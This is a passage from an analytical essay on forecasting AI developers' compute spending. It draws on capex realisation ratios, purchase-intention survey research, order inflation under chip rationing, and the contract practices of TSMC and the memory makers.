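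Rising prices can push spending above plan without adding any compute. Suppose a company plans to buy 100,000 servers at $300,000 each, for $30 billion. The price rises to $345,000 and it buys only 90,000. It has spent $31.1 billion, for a realisation ratio of 1.04, but has 10% fewer servers than planned. The ABS removes price changes from its figures for quarterly spending but calculates its realisation ratios in current prices, so the ratios combine changes in price and quantity. Meta publishes only dollar figures. A government that wants to know about compute should therefore ask developers how many chips they expect to receive as well as how much they expect to pay.

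Unplanned growth probably explains more. A company's plan at the start of a year mostly contains projects that managers have already approved. The ABS asks businesses to answer on the same basis as their own management accounts, which presumably leaves out a warehouse or data centre proposed later in the year. Approvals during the year add to the total, and there are more of them in good years. This fits the ABS's observation that businesses underestimate their spending when conditions improve, and Lamont's finding that they exceed their plans when profits are high.

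Meta's recent history fits too. Its revenue grew by 22% in 2024 (Meta, 2025) and by 22% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 26% higher than a year earlier.

But Meta can no longer pay for the expansion entirely out of current earnings. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $34.9 billion on capex, while its operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash. Its long-term debt had doubled during 2025, to $58.7 billion. It still held $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is in no immediate difficulty, but a plan that depends on borrowing can fail for reasons that a plan funded from profits can't, such as a rise in interest rates or a loss of confidence among lenders. Forecasters who have only seen AI companies exceed their guidance don't yet know how these plans hold up in a downturn. In Australia, the ratios fell when the economy turned.

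### Totals that cover many years

Meta's guidance covers one year at a time, so its accuracy becomes known within months. OpenAI's compute plan has mostly been reported as a single total for several years ahead, and that total changed several times in 2025 and 2026. The reported total can change without any change in the underlying plan, as it does for the invented developer below, which spends exactly $50 billion a year on compute from 2026 to 2031 and never revises its plan.

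| What the reported total covers | Total |
|---|---|
| All compute spending from 2026 to 2031 | $300 billion |
| All compute spending from 2026 to 2029 | $200 billion |
| Only the contracts signed so far | $120 billion |
| All compute spending to 2031, plus what landlords spend on building its data centres | $360 billion |

If four news reports gave these figures in this order, OpenAI would seem to have cut its plan by a third, cut it again and then tripled it. Before comparing two totals for OpenAI, a forecaster has to know the last year each one covers, whether it includes all expected spending or only signed contracts, and whose spending it counts. The last row also counts some money twice, because OpenAI's rent pays for the landlord's buildings. Adding OpenAI's compute budget to the capital spending of its cloud suppliers causes the same error.

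Even a clearly defined total takes years to test. A developer that intends to spend $300 billion over six years might plan to spend $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $90 billion in the last. If it has spent only $15 billion after two years, instead of the planned $30 billion, the shortfall is just 5% of the total, but the realisation ratio is 0.5 for the only years anyone can check. The developer can also keep the total and move the missing amount into later years, much as xAI kept saying that Grok 5 was a few months away.

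A survey can avoid this by asking for each year's amount separately and recording the date of each answer. Outsiders have few such figures for OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates of its research spending are at least annual, but they are too uncertain to be a good check on what OpenAI had planned.

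## What purchase-intention surveys predict

The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers only once, and the record of the companies' public plans is short and patchy. Researchers have studied shoppers' plans for far longer. Since the 1940s the US government and private firms have asked households whether they mean to buy cars, houses and appliances, and have often checked later who did. This research shows how much the wording of a question matters and whether the answers add information that past sales don't provide, though a family choosing a car has little in common with a company planning a training run.

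### Yes or no, five points or a probability

*Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) reports that the Conference Board, an American business research group, asked households whether anyone planned to buy a car or a house in the next six months, and let them answer yes, no or maybe. Market researchers more often ask how likely someone is to buy a product within a set number of months, and offer five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a finding that 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients regularly use such measures.

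A "yes" to a purchase-intention question is hard to interpret, because someone who sees a 30% chance of buying a car could reasonably answer yes, no or "don't know". In *Anticipations and Purchases*, the economist Juster (1964) suggested that statements of intention are implicitly statements of probability, and that researchers might do better to ask for the probability.

Two years later, Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, explained why yes-or-no surveys had forecast so poorly. The share of all households that buy is the sum of two parts:

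share who buy = (share who say yes × their buying rate) + (share who say no × their buying rate)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 households say they plan to buy and half of them do, while 900 say they don't plan to buy and 10% of them buy anyway. The households without plans make 90 of the 140 purchases. If their buying rate rises to 13% the next year and nothing else changes, purchases rise by 19%, but the survey results stay the same and don't predict the increase. In the real data too, people who said they had no plans made most of the purchases and accounted for most of the change from year to year.

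In July 1964, the US Census Bureau tested asking households for purchase probabilities instead of intentions. A few days after its regular survey of buying intentions, interviewers returned to about 800 households and showed them a card with eleven levels, from "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)" down to "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". They returned in January 1965 to ask what the households had bought.

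Households' stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as their yes-or-no answers did. Once Juster knew a household's stated probability, knowing its stated intention did not improve the prediction. Many people who had said no gave a probability above zero. About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" to the intentions question, and all of them could give a probability.

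The design of the card affected the answers. In an earlier trial with 97 households, the card asked about people's "plans", and those with no plan presumably answered zero even if they might well buy. That trial produced little more information than an ordinary intentions survey. In another trial, with 192 households near Detroit, the card gave numerical odds only for the midpoint ("50-50"), and answers bunched there. The bunching disappeared when the Census Bureau gave numerical odds for every level.

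Even with the better card, people's probabilities were too low on average, so a probability survey still needs correcting. The mean probability of buying a car within six months was 0.12, but 17% of households bought one, even though strikes had cut the supply of new cars that autumn. Households bought about 40% more cars than they had forecast, about the same gap as between Australian businesses' first plans for 2025–26 and their actual spending.

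This is an argument against the form of the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule for AI developers, which never defined "plans". A question such as "What is the probability that you will start a training run above 10^26 operations before 15 July?" avoids that problem. It also gets an informative answer from a company that has no plan but might well form one by May.

### What an honest yes or no leaves open

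Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, considered an ideal case in which people know the true probability that they will do something, and say yes if it is above one half and no if it is below. Even then, the answers only set limits on how many people will act.

Suppose everyone surveyed has a 51% chance of working next October. All of them correctly say they expect to work, since that is more likely than not, and about half of them do. The gap between 100% and 51% doesn't mean that anyone misjudged their chances.

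The limits follow from the assumption that people say yes when they think their chance of acting is at least one half. At least 50% of those who say yes should then act, and at most 50% of those who say no. If 40% say yes, the overall rate must lie between 20% (half of the 40% and none of the rest) and 70% (all of the 40% and half of the rest). The gap between the limits is always 50 percentage points.

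In a 1970 US survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. The demographers who ran the survey tried to explain why the women had overestimated. By Manski's reasoning, any share from about 20% to 70% was compatible with perfect answers, so the gap may not have needed an explanation.

Real answers don't always stay within the limits. Manski used a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they would be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of the men who didn't expect to be, consistent with his assumptions. But only 16% of the men who expected to be taking vocational courses were taking them, when his assumptions imply that at least half would be. Likewise, only 41% of the women who said they would have their next child within two years did.

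Manski's remedy is also to ask for probabilities. Suppose five developers have true chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 of starting a large run this year. If the survey asks for a yes or no, the two with chances above 0.5 say yes, and a forecaster can infer only that the expected number of runs is between 1 and 3.5. If the developers give their probabilities, the forecaster can add them up to get 2.8.

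These limits apply to large groups whose members' outcomes are mostly independent, and frontier developers are not such a group. Five companies that each had a 51% chance of going ahead with a run would all answer yes, but even if their outcomes were independent, there would be a 48% chance that no more than two went ahead. If most of the declared runs never happened, officials could not infer from one year's data that the companies had answered badly.

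Manski also distinguished asking what people expect to do from asking what they would do if they had to choose today. Suppose a developer will start a run only if a smaller test succeeds, which it thinks is 60% likely. The run would earn $100 million after a successful test and lose $300 million after a failed one. The developer should say yes if asked whether it expects to start the run, but no if asked whether it would commit to the run today, because committing now would lose $60 million on average. Manski preferred the question about expectations for forecasting, because the forecaster can interpret the answer without knowing how the respondent makes decisions.

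### A correlation of 0.53

Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) combined results for 87 behaviours, including many besides shopping, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. The square of that correlation, 28%, is the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for. The other 72% comes from things stated intentions don't capture, such as changes of mind, obstacles and errors in the answers.

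Suppose that half of 1,000 people say they will do something and that half of the 1,000 do it. If the correlation between intention and behaviour is 0.53, about 380 of the 500 who said yes do it, and so do about 120 of the 500 who said no. Nearly a quarter of the 1,000 therefore do the opposite of what they said. Stated intentions are a good deal more accurate than tossing a coin, which would be wrong half the time, but they are a weak basis for predicting what any one person will do.

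The figure is a little below METR's 0.6 for individual programmers and far below Lamont's 0.87 for American business investment as a whole. A regulator who wants to know whether one developer will start a training run in the autumn faces a problem more like the psychologists' than Lamont's.

### When intentions predict better

The average hides large differences between kinds of purchase. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) examines when buyers' intentions are most accurate. The middle column below gives its findings about consumers. The last column is inference about AI companies, which the paper did not study.

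| Circumstance | Intentions predict better for | Inference for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | existing products than new ones | plans to update a current model should be more reliable than plans for a first run on a new cluster |
| Type of good | durable goods than non-durable ones | a large training run, which is expensive and planned well ahead, should be easier to predict than a minor release |
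| Horizon | short periods than long ones | a plan stated in July for September should be more reliable than one stated in April |
| Question | a specific brand or model than a whole category | ask about an identified run, with its size and starting date, rather than about "larger models" |

These circumstances can work against each other. A company's largest training run yet resembles a durable good because it is expensive and carefully planned, but it is also new and planned far in advance. xAI's Grok 5 was such a project and has been delayed repeatedly, while Grok 4.6, a smaller step, arrived in the month xAI had named. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the consumer findings.

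The advice to ask specific questions needs some care with AI developers because, unlike car buyers, they can rename the product they were asked about. A question should identify a training run by details that are harder to change, such as the cluster and the planned compute.

Armstrong and colleagues list six conditions for intentions to be useful, taken from Armstrong's earlier work. The event should be important. The respondent should be the person who decides, have a plan, be able to carry it out, and answer truthfully. New information should be unlikely to change the plan.

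A large training run clearly meets the first two conditions. The company's ability to carry it out depends on chips and electricity from other companies. New information often changes plans, as it seems to have done with GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Astra. The person who fills in a government form may be a lawyer who hears about a change of plan some time after the engineers do. A buyer competing for scarce supplies may also gain by overstating its needs.

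### Intentions against past sales

Even if intentions correlate with purchases, a survey may not be worth running. If about 20% of households buy a car every year, a forecaster who predicts 20% again will be nearly right without asking anyone. In 1966 Juster thought nobody had yet shown that intentions could consistently predict purchases of durable goods well. Armstrong and colleagues compared intentions directly with a simple extrapolation of past sales.

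The data covered car buying in France from 1977 to 1988 and in the United States from 1961 to 1965 and from 1987 to 1989, as well as American subscriptions to wireless telephone services from 1993 to 1996. In each case, researchers later checked what the people surveyed had bought. The samples ranged from 100 people for each wireless question to more than 124,000 per period in the later American car survey.

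For cars, which showed no clear trend, the extrapolation assumed that the share of people buying would stay the same. For wireless services, which were growing quickly, it added half the past growth rate. The researchers tried four ways of forecasting from intentions, each using past purchases to correct the answers (for example, by assuming that people who say "yes" will buy at the same rate as last time). The table gives each method's average error as a fraction of the error from assuming no change, so lower is better.

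| Data | Months ahead | Number of forecasts | Extrapolated sales | Typical intentions method | Average of the intentions forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars | 14 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| US wireless services | 2 to 12 | 48 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.59–0.74 |

Every intentions method was more accurate than extrapolation from past sales on every data set. A simple average of the different intentions forecasts was more accurate still, with errors about a third smaller than those of extrapolation and 5.5% smaller than those of a typical intentions method. The average did not include the extrapolation forecast, so the gain from adding a survey to past sales comes from the correction step inside each method.

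The gain can be small in absolute terms. For French car purchases, extrapolation had an error of about 3.3% of the number of buyers, and the averaged intentions forecast had an error of 2.3%. A carmaker planning production might pay for that improvement. Two of the American car series contain only three or four forecasts each, too few to say much about either one alone.

The only earlier comparison, Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997), found the opposite: past sales predicted car and house purchases better than the Conference Board's surveys of buying plans did. Armstrong and colleagues applied their own method to that data and the earlier study's method to their own data. Extrapolating from past sales was still more accurate on the Conference Board data, and intentions were still more accurate on the other data, so the difference came from the data and not the method of analysis.

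Armstrong and colleagues suspected that two features of the Conference Board's survey affected its results: its crude three-answer question and its sample of about 3,000 households a month, few of which would buy a car or a house in any six months. The Conference Board also never went back to the same households, so researchers had to compare its answers with sales figures from elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues couldn't prove that any of this affected the results and called for more research.

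If they were right, developers' public statements are closer to the Conference Board's data than to the better surveys. The statements are vague, and outsiders check them against estimates from other sources. The Bureau's proposed quarterly filings would have come from the same companies each quarter, so officials could have matched each plan with its outcome.

The gain for AI is harder to estimate because the extrapolation would be different. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so "no change" would be a terrible forecast and a forecaster would extend the trend. The wireless data come closest to this case. Armstrong and colleagues expected intentions to help less there, because new information could change people's minds, but the gains were about as large as for cars. They also suggest relying more on intentions when large changes are coming and people know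 a lot about their own future behaviour. AI developers probably meet both conditions, at least for the next few months.

All four methods use past purchases to correct new answers. New products have no past purchases, and Armstrong and colleagues decline to generalise about them. A government surveying AI developers for the first time also lacks past outcomes, so it has to wait for at least one round of them before it can correct the answers.

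### How asking changes behaviour

Asking people about their intentions can change what they do. Someone who tells an interviewer that she will probably buy a car may think about it more afterwards and become more likely to buy one. Surveys then look more accurate than they would be for people who weren't surveyed.

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) measured how answering a survey affects the link between purchase intentions and purchases in three large field studies of consumers. They used survey answers to work out how characteristics such as past behaviour related to stated intentions, and from this estimated the intentions of similar people who had not been surveyed. They then compared the estimated intentions with what both groups bought. The correlation between intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among the people who had been surveyed.

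If the average correlation of 0.53 came entirely from surveyed people, and asking them had inflated it by 58%, the correlation for people nobody asked would be only about 0.34. Intentions would then explain about 11% of the variation in behaviour instead of 28%. This is a rough illustration, because the 0.53 and the 58% come from different kinds of data.

Heij and Franses (2006), in *Prediction beyond the Survey Sample*, adapted the method to yes-or-no purchases and tried it in two Dutch supermarkets. Interviewers asked some customers about ready meals and tinned vegetables as they entered, and others only as they left. Only 39 of 360 customers bought the products, so the researchers copied those buyers' records seven times to get enough purchases to analyse. The results illustrate how to make the correction but are poor evidence of how big it should be.

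Armstrong and colleagues checked whether the effect could explain their results. For wireless services, they also had subscription figures from a separate sample of households and from a firm that tracked the whole market. Intentions still predicted those figures better than extrapolation did, so the advantage did not come only from asking people about their intentions.

The following claims about companies are inferences. A compulsory survey could affect a company's smaller decisions, though it would not lead a board to approve a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. To fill in the form, the company may have to settle on a starting date that its teams had left open. Once a manager has signed the form, the company may prefer keeping that date to explaining a change.

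Market researchers worry that asking people about their plans changes what they do, mainly because they survey a few thousand people to predict the behaviour of millions they never asked. A government that surveys every frontier developer has almost no one else to predict. If being asked makes companies keep more closely to their plans, the government's forecasts improve. But the resulting conversion rate, the share of stated plans that companies carry out, would be less reliable if applied to statements outside the survey, such as a date that an executive mentions in an interview and nobody at the company has signed.

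## Over-ordering when chips are scarce

A company that exaggerates its plans to a chip supplier may get more chips, whereas a household gains nothing by exaggerating its plans to a survey interviewer. This is a problem for forecasters because an order looks like the best kind of stated plan, since it names a product, a quantity and a delivery date, and comes from the people who control the budget. A soft order is a forecast purchase that the buyer can cancel freely, while a firm order is a binding purchase order. Soft orders make it easy for buyers to engage in forecast inflation, which means stating a larger future purchase than they expect to make.

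### Sharing out 100 chips

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, explained why perfectly sensible buyers inflate their orders. Their argument is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips and two buyers need 80 each. The supplier has to ration, and it divides the chips in proportion to the orders:

chips received = 100 × own order ÷ total orders

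| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Stated demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 160 |
| 160 | 80 | 67 | 33 | 240 |
| 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| 160 | 160 | 50 | 50 | 320 |

Suppose two buyers each need 80 chips, and a supplier with only 100 divides them in proportion to the orders. If both buyers order what they need, each gets 50. Buyer A can raise its share to 67 by ordering 160, and can get all 80 by ordering 320. Buyer B expects this and inflates its own order. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, but the supplier has orders for 320 chips when the buyers need only 160.

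If cancelling is free, the two buyers can keep raising their orders. A buyer gets its full 80 by ordering four times as much as its rival, so the best reply to an order of 320 is 1,280, and the best reply to that is 5,120. Neither buyer ends up with more chips than if both had ordered honestly, and the supplier can no longer tell from the orders how much to build. Lee and colleagues write that such orders have "little or even negative informational value" for a manufacturer planning its capacity.

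Buyers inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, so orders are close to what they need in quiet periods but far above it in a boom. A forecaster who corrected boom orders using the ratio of orders to purchases from a quiet year would correct them too little. The distortion also grows along a supply chain, because retailers pad their orders when they expect the wholesaler to run short, and the wholesaler pads its own when it expects the manufacturer to ration.

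### What a cancellation cost does

The buyers in Lee and colleagues' model settle on finite orders because they don't know how much the supplier will make. If output is high, the supplier fills every order in full, and a buyer that padded its order pays to hold goods it can't sell.

A simplified version shows how the limit works. Suppose both buyers see an even chance that supply will be short (100 chips again) and an even chance that it will be ample. Each buyer loses a profit of v on every chip that it needs and doesn't get. If supply is ample, it pays c to cancel each chip above the 80 it needs. When both buyers order z chips, ordering one more brings a buyer about 25/z extra chips in a shortage. At orders of 100 each, for example, one more chip ordered means a quarter of a chip more received. A buyer keeps adding to its order until the expected gain equals the expected cost:

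½ × v × 25/z = ½ × c, which gives z = 25 × v/c

| Cost of cancelling a chip, as a share of v | Each buyer's order | Stated demand ÷ true need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 5% | 500 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 250 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 125 | 1.6 |
| 31% or more | 80 | 1.0 |

So a modest cancellation fee leaves plenty of order inflation, and a large one removes it. The result also depends on how likely the buyers think a shortage is. If they put the chance at 80% instead of 50%, a fee of 20% produces orders of 500 each, not 125. If they are certain of a shortage, no cancellation fee has any effect, because neither expects to cancel anything. Cancellation fees therefore work worst in the conditions that chip buyers have faced in 2026, when nobody expects the shortage to end soon. A cost that falls on every chip ordered, such as interest on a deposit, still restrains buyers in those conditions.

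Lee and colleagues list other remedies. A supplier can ration scarce goods by each customer's past purchases, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that customers gain nothing by padding their orders. But this would hurt a young AI company whose needs have grown tenfold since last year. A supplier can also limit how much an order may change. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and is then bound by it. A buyer that began at 100 could still cut its order to 59.5, so it could inflate its forecast somewhat, but much less than if it could change the order freely.

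### One chip maker and 3,031 orders

The theory predicts inflated orders, and Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) studied real soft orders in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. From September 1999 to July 2001, they tracked 3,031 orders between one of the world's largest chip makers and its 78 suppliers of production equipment. The tools cost about $1.4 million on average and up to $10 million.

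The chip maker sent its suppliers soft orders two years or more ahead. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before the delivery date, and until then it could move the date or cancel. Suppliers often needed longer than that to build a tool, so to deliver on time they had to start work on orders the chip maker could still cancel.

The chip maker, a rich and experienced company planning for its own factories, converted 53.2% of its soft orders into firm ones and cancelled the rest. Before an order became firm, the company also moved the requested delivery date by 3.76 months on average, and by 51.2 months in the most extreme case.

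Terwiesch and colleagues calculated the 3.76 months by adding up every date change in either direction, so it doesn't measure delay. An order moved from May to March and then to June scored five months, although the final date was only one month later than the first. The measured slip can also depend on which requested date is used. The buyer of one tool in the sample first wanted it on 30 December 2000, then asked for September, August and September again. It arrived on 30 October, two months early by the first date and more than six weeks late by the last.

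### How much of the 46.8% was inflation

A buyer that cancelled an order had not necessarily exaggerated its needs. Demand for chips may have fallen, or the buyer's existing machines may have worked better than expected, and the supplier had no way to check. The sample runs into the slump of 2001, when worldwide chip sales fell by about a third, so some of the cancelled orders must have been honest plans that buyers dropped because of the slump.

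Terwiesch and colleagues represented the state of the market in their model with a yes-or-no variable for whether the equipment industry was booking more orders than it was shipping. The odds of cancellation were only about 2% lower when it was. This is some evidence that the slump doesn't account for most of the cancellations, but such a crude variable could easily miss part of the slump's effect.

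The type of tool made much more difference. The odds of cancellation for orders for development factories, where the company tries out new processes, were about a quarter of those for other orders. The odds were about 70% higher for tools for the new 12-inch wafers than for tools for the older size, which fits the finding that shoppers' intentions predict purchases of existing products better than purchases of new ones. With all its variables, the model correctly predicted the outcome of more than 70% of orders, compared with 53% for always guessing "firm".

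The chip maker also bought each kind of tool from a single supplier, so it couldn't place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one. Buyers of AI chips often can, so they might cancel a larger share of their orders.

### Penalties on both sides

Suppliers seem to have taken the chip maker's past behaviour into account. For every month the chip maker moved an order's date, the tool took about a quarter of a month longer to arrive. Past cancellations mattered too, mostly when suppliers were busy. In an upturn, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days if the chip maker had cancelled none of its recent orders with a supplier to 91.2 days if it had cancelled 45% of them. In a downturn, it rose only from 7.6 to 14.1 days. Terwiesch and colleagues summarise this as 1.59 days of delay for each percentage point of cancellations, which matches the upturn figures, but the downturn figures work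 out at about 0.14 days.

The chip maker retaliated by cancelling more often with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues compare the relationship to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does.

But they overstate the size of this retaliation. They read their model's coefficient of 0.190 on past lateness as meaning that one week of lateness makes a later cancellation 19 percentage points more likely. The model is a logit, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and its coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds, not in the probability. At the sample's cancellation rate of 46.8%, the odds are 0.468 ÷ 0.532, or 0.88. Multiplying them by e^0.19, or 1.21, gives 1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 51.5%, an increase of 4.7 points.

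The coefficient's unit is also uncertain. Terwiesch and colleagues report average lateness in months. If the coefficient is in months too, a week of lateness adds only about one point. The retaliation is still statistically clear, but it is small, and suppliers react much more strongly to cancellations during a boom.

The chip maker later redesigned its system and began giving suppliers ranges instead of single figures. With a range such as "between 5 and 10 tools this year", the supplier can see how unsure the buyer is, and the buyer doesn't have to revise the range if it turns out to need six.

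### Cisco in 2001

A well-known case of a supplier believing inflated orders comes from the same slump. Cisco, which makes internet routing equipment, could not keep up with demand in 2000. Customers waited months for deliveries, and many reportedly placed the same order with more than one seller, planning to keep whichever arrived first. Cisco committed to buying large quantities of components. Demand collapsed around the end of the year, and in spring 2001 Cisco took a charge of about $2.25 billion for inventory it no longer expected to sell.

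Duplicate orders can't have been the only cause, because many of Cisco's customers were young telecoms and internet companies that wanted the equipment and then ran out of money. The result was the same for the supplier, but customers running out of money is a separate risk for a forecaster. Asking customers whether they need the goods will expose a duplicate order but not a sincere buyer who is about to go bankrupt.

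### Are AI companies over-ordering accelerators?

Accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them and orders them from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them. AI developers buy accelerators from Nvidia or rent them from cloud companies, which also buy from Nvidia.

TSMC's customers have an incentive to inflate their forecasts when chips are scarce, because a larger forecast may get them more chips. TSMC has said that the shortage will last for years and that it doesn't want to raise its prices sharply, according to Techzine's *TSMC expects AI chip shortage to persist for years*. A price high enough to balance supply and demand would remove the need for rationing, but a company that keeps its price lower has to decide who goes without. TSMC traditionally uses its customers' annual forecasts to guide these decisions,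 as Maruccia explains in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*.

Maruccia also reports that TSMC refused requests for extra production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, and that TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. Real demand could have been three times capacity or much less. In the rationing example, buyers asked for about three times the supply (320 against 100) but needed only 1.6 times the supply.

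Orders can also double without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 accelerators and asks two cloud companies for an offer. Each orders 10,000 from Nvidia to be ready to win the contract, so Nvidia sees demand for 20,000.

However, inflated orders normally come to light when supply loosens and buyers cancel what they never needed. In 2024, press reports said that waiting times for Nvidia's H100 had fallen from most of a year to a few months. No wave of cancellations followed, and Nvidia's data centre revenue kept rising every quarter through 2025. Large buyers such as Meta also spent at least as much on capital investment as they had said they would. If they had padded their orders with Nvidia, either the padding was small or they found a use for the extra chips.

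The test was only partial, because Nvidia released a new generation of chips soon afterwards and buyers moved their orders to it. As long as each new chip is scarce when it arrives, supply never catches up for long enough to expose the phantom orders for the previous one. Given the incentives, I expect some orders were inflated, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### TSMC asks its customers' customers

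TSMC has more to lose from phantom orders than any other company in the chip supply chain. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, whether AI demand was a bubble. Wei said he was "also very nervous about it" because TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in one year and a mistake would be a disaster.

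Wei said he had spent three or four months talking to his customers and then to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". When he asked whether they would have enough electricity, they told him they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that he should worry about TSMC's output instead.

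Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which examines the chips' final use rather than orders alone. It also addresses the risk that caused many of Cisco's customers to fail, at least for the biggest buyers, whose profits from other businesses can pay for the chips. It is less informative about developers that depend on investors' money and rent their chips from those buyers.

The check is weaker against inflated demand. The cloud companies want TSMC to build as much capacity as possible. If it builds too little, they can't get enough chips, and if it builds too much, TSMC bears most of the loss and chips become cheaper. They had good reason to reassure Wei, and the evidence they showed him was their own. None of them could know whether a rival was counting on the same tenant. As a second safeguard, TSMC makes its own estimate of the whole market instead of simply adding up its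 customers' requests. On that basis, it expects revenue from AI accelerators to grow by between 50% and 60% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it roughly ninefold.

By June 2026 Wei was less worried about building too much. He called that year's growth "insane" and said TSMC was speeding up its expansion to avoid becoming the bottleneck (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

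### Memory makers ask who the chips are for

Accelerators also need large amounts of memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of it. The memory industry has often built factories in a boom and lost money in the slump that followed. Demand from AI data centres set off a rush for memory that filled nearly all the production slots for 2026, according to KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*.

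In January 2026 the big three memory chip makers were asking buyers to name their customers and the quantities those customers wanted, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). One buyer said the makers had asked whether its customers' demand was "real", according to EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*. The makers feared that buyers would inflate their orders and cancel late, and an AI chip and server executive said that some companies do over-order when chips are scarce, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026). All three accounts rely on one Nikkei Asia report, so they count as a single piece of evidence. Still, it is the most direct sign that suppliers thought some of their orders did not reflect real demand.

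Rising prices also gave buyers a reason to order too much. ITdaily's *Memory manufacturers to ban hoarding in an attempt to stabilize the market* points out that prices were rising so fast that a laptop maker could save money by buying what it would need in several months. The buyer pays for these orders and takes delivery, so they aren't phantom orders and their conversion rate is 100%. They still mislead forecasters by making this year's demand look like a new normal level when part of it belongs to next year.

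Samsung's stock of DRAM, the main type of memory, had fallen to about six weeks of supply, roughly half the usual level, according to TrendForce. Low stocks at the makers can't show which motive is stronger, because the chips may have gone either straight into servers or into the buyers' warehouses.

### Cash up front

Buyers lose very little by exaggerating their needs when asked, so memory makers began requiring financial commitments. They used to sell through quarterly talks and short-term orders but now sign agreements of up to five years, according to The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026). These contracts cover as much as 70% of the makers' capacity, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026). Samsung's advance payments from customers grew by 70.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Wang's *Samsung advances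 jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* (2026).

Micron's terms are the best documented. Its "take-or-pay" contracts require the customer to pay for the agreed volume each year until the end of 2030, whether or not it wants the chips. By summer 2026 Micron had signed 16, with a minimum value of about $100 billion and nearly $18 billion in cash deposits, according to International Business Times' *Micron Warns Customers Who Skip Long-Term Chip Contracts Risk Losing Future Memory*. Micron's chief business officer warned that buyers who didn't sign might get little in the next shortage.

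Many contracts across the industry now require customers to prepay 25% to 30% of the cost, a Citi analyst says in Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The model above can roughly estimate the effect of these deposits. Assume that a buyer who cancels loses a deposit of 30% of the price, and that the chance of a shortage is again one half. For a phone maker that would earn a profit of half a chip's price by using it, the deposit equals 60% of that profit, well above the 31% needed to stop it from inflating its order. For an AI developer that would earn twice the price, the deposit equals only 15% of the profit, so it would order 167 chips when it needs 80.

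A take-or-pay contract makes over-ordering much more expensive. If the developer could recover only a fifth of the price by reselling unwanted chips after the shortage ended, it would lose 80% of the price on each, or 40% of the profit from a chip it needs. On these assumptions it would order 80.

The contracts may not be as firm as they look. Memory makers have signed long-term deals before, and customers abandoned them when prices fell. Some investors expect the same again if demand weakens, according to CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*. Micron can keep the $18 billion it has already received, which improves on the old handshake deals, but that is less than a fifth of the $100 billion total. If a supplier holds a customer to the rest in a slump, it may lose that customer, a risk the equipment makers in Terwiesch and colleagues' sample understood.

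### When everyone offers the same commitment

A costly promise helps a supplier identify serious buyers only if some buyers refuse to make it. Hindustan Times repeats a fund manager's account of a conversation with Elon Musk, who had offered Samsung a long-term purchase commitment for Tesla. Samsung's chairman replied that everyone was offering that. Musk then offered to guarantee finance for new factories and got the same answer. The story is second-hand, but it is consistent with the article's reports that buyers are camping out near Korean factories and that SK Hynix has sold its DRAM through 2029.

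Small buyers have also learned that suppliers may not keep their promises. An American maker of defence communications equipment ordered servers months ahead and heard in late May that they were on their way, but days later was told that the supplier had given them to a more important customer. Suppliers backed out of agreements with Framework, a small computer company, and its chief executive said that it no longer makes "any assumptions about orders until we see the order get filled". Wang (2026) reports in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a distributor in Japan has stopped taking new customers because it can't fully supply its existing ones.

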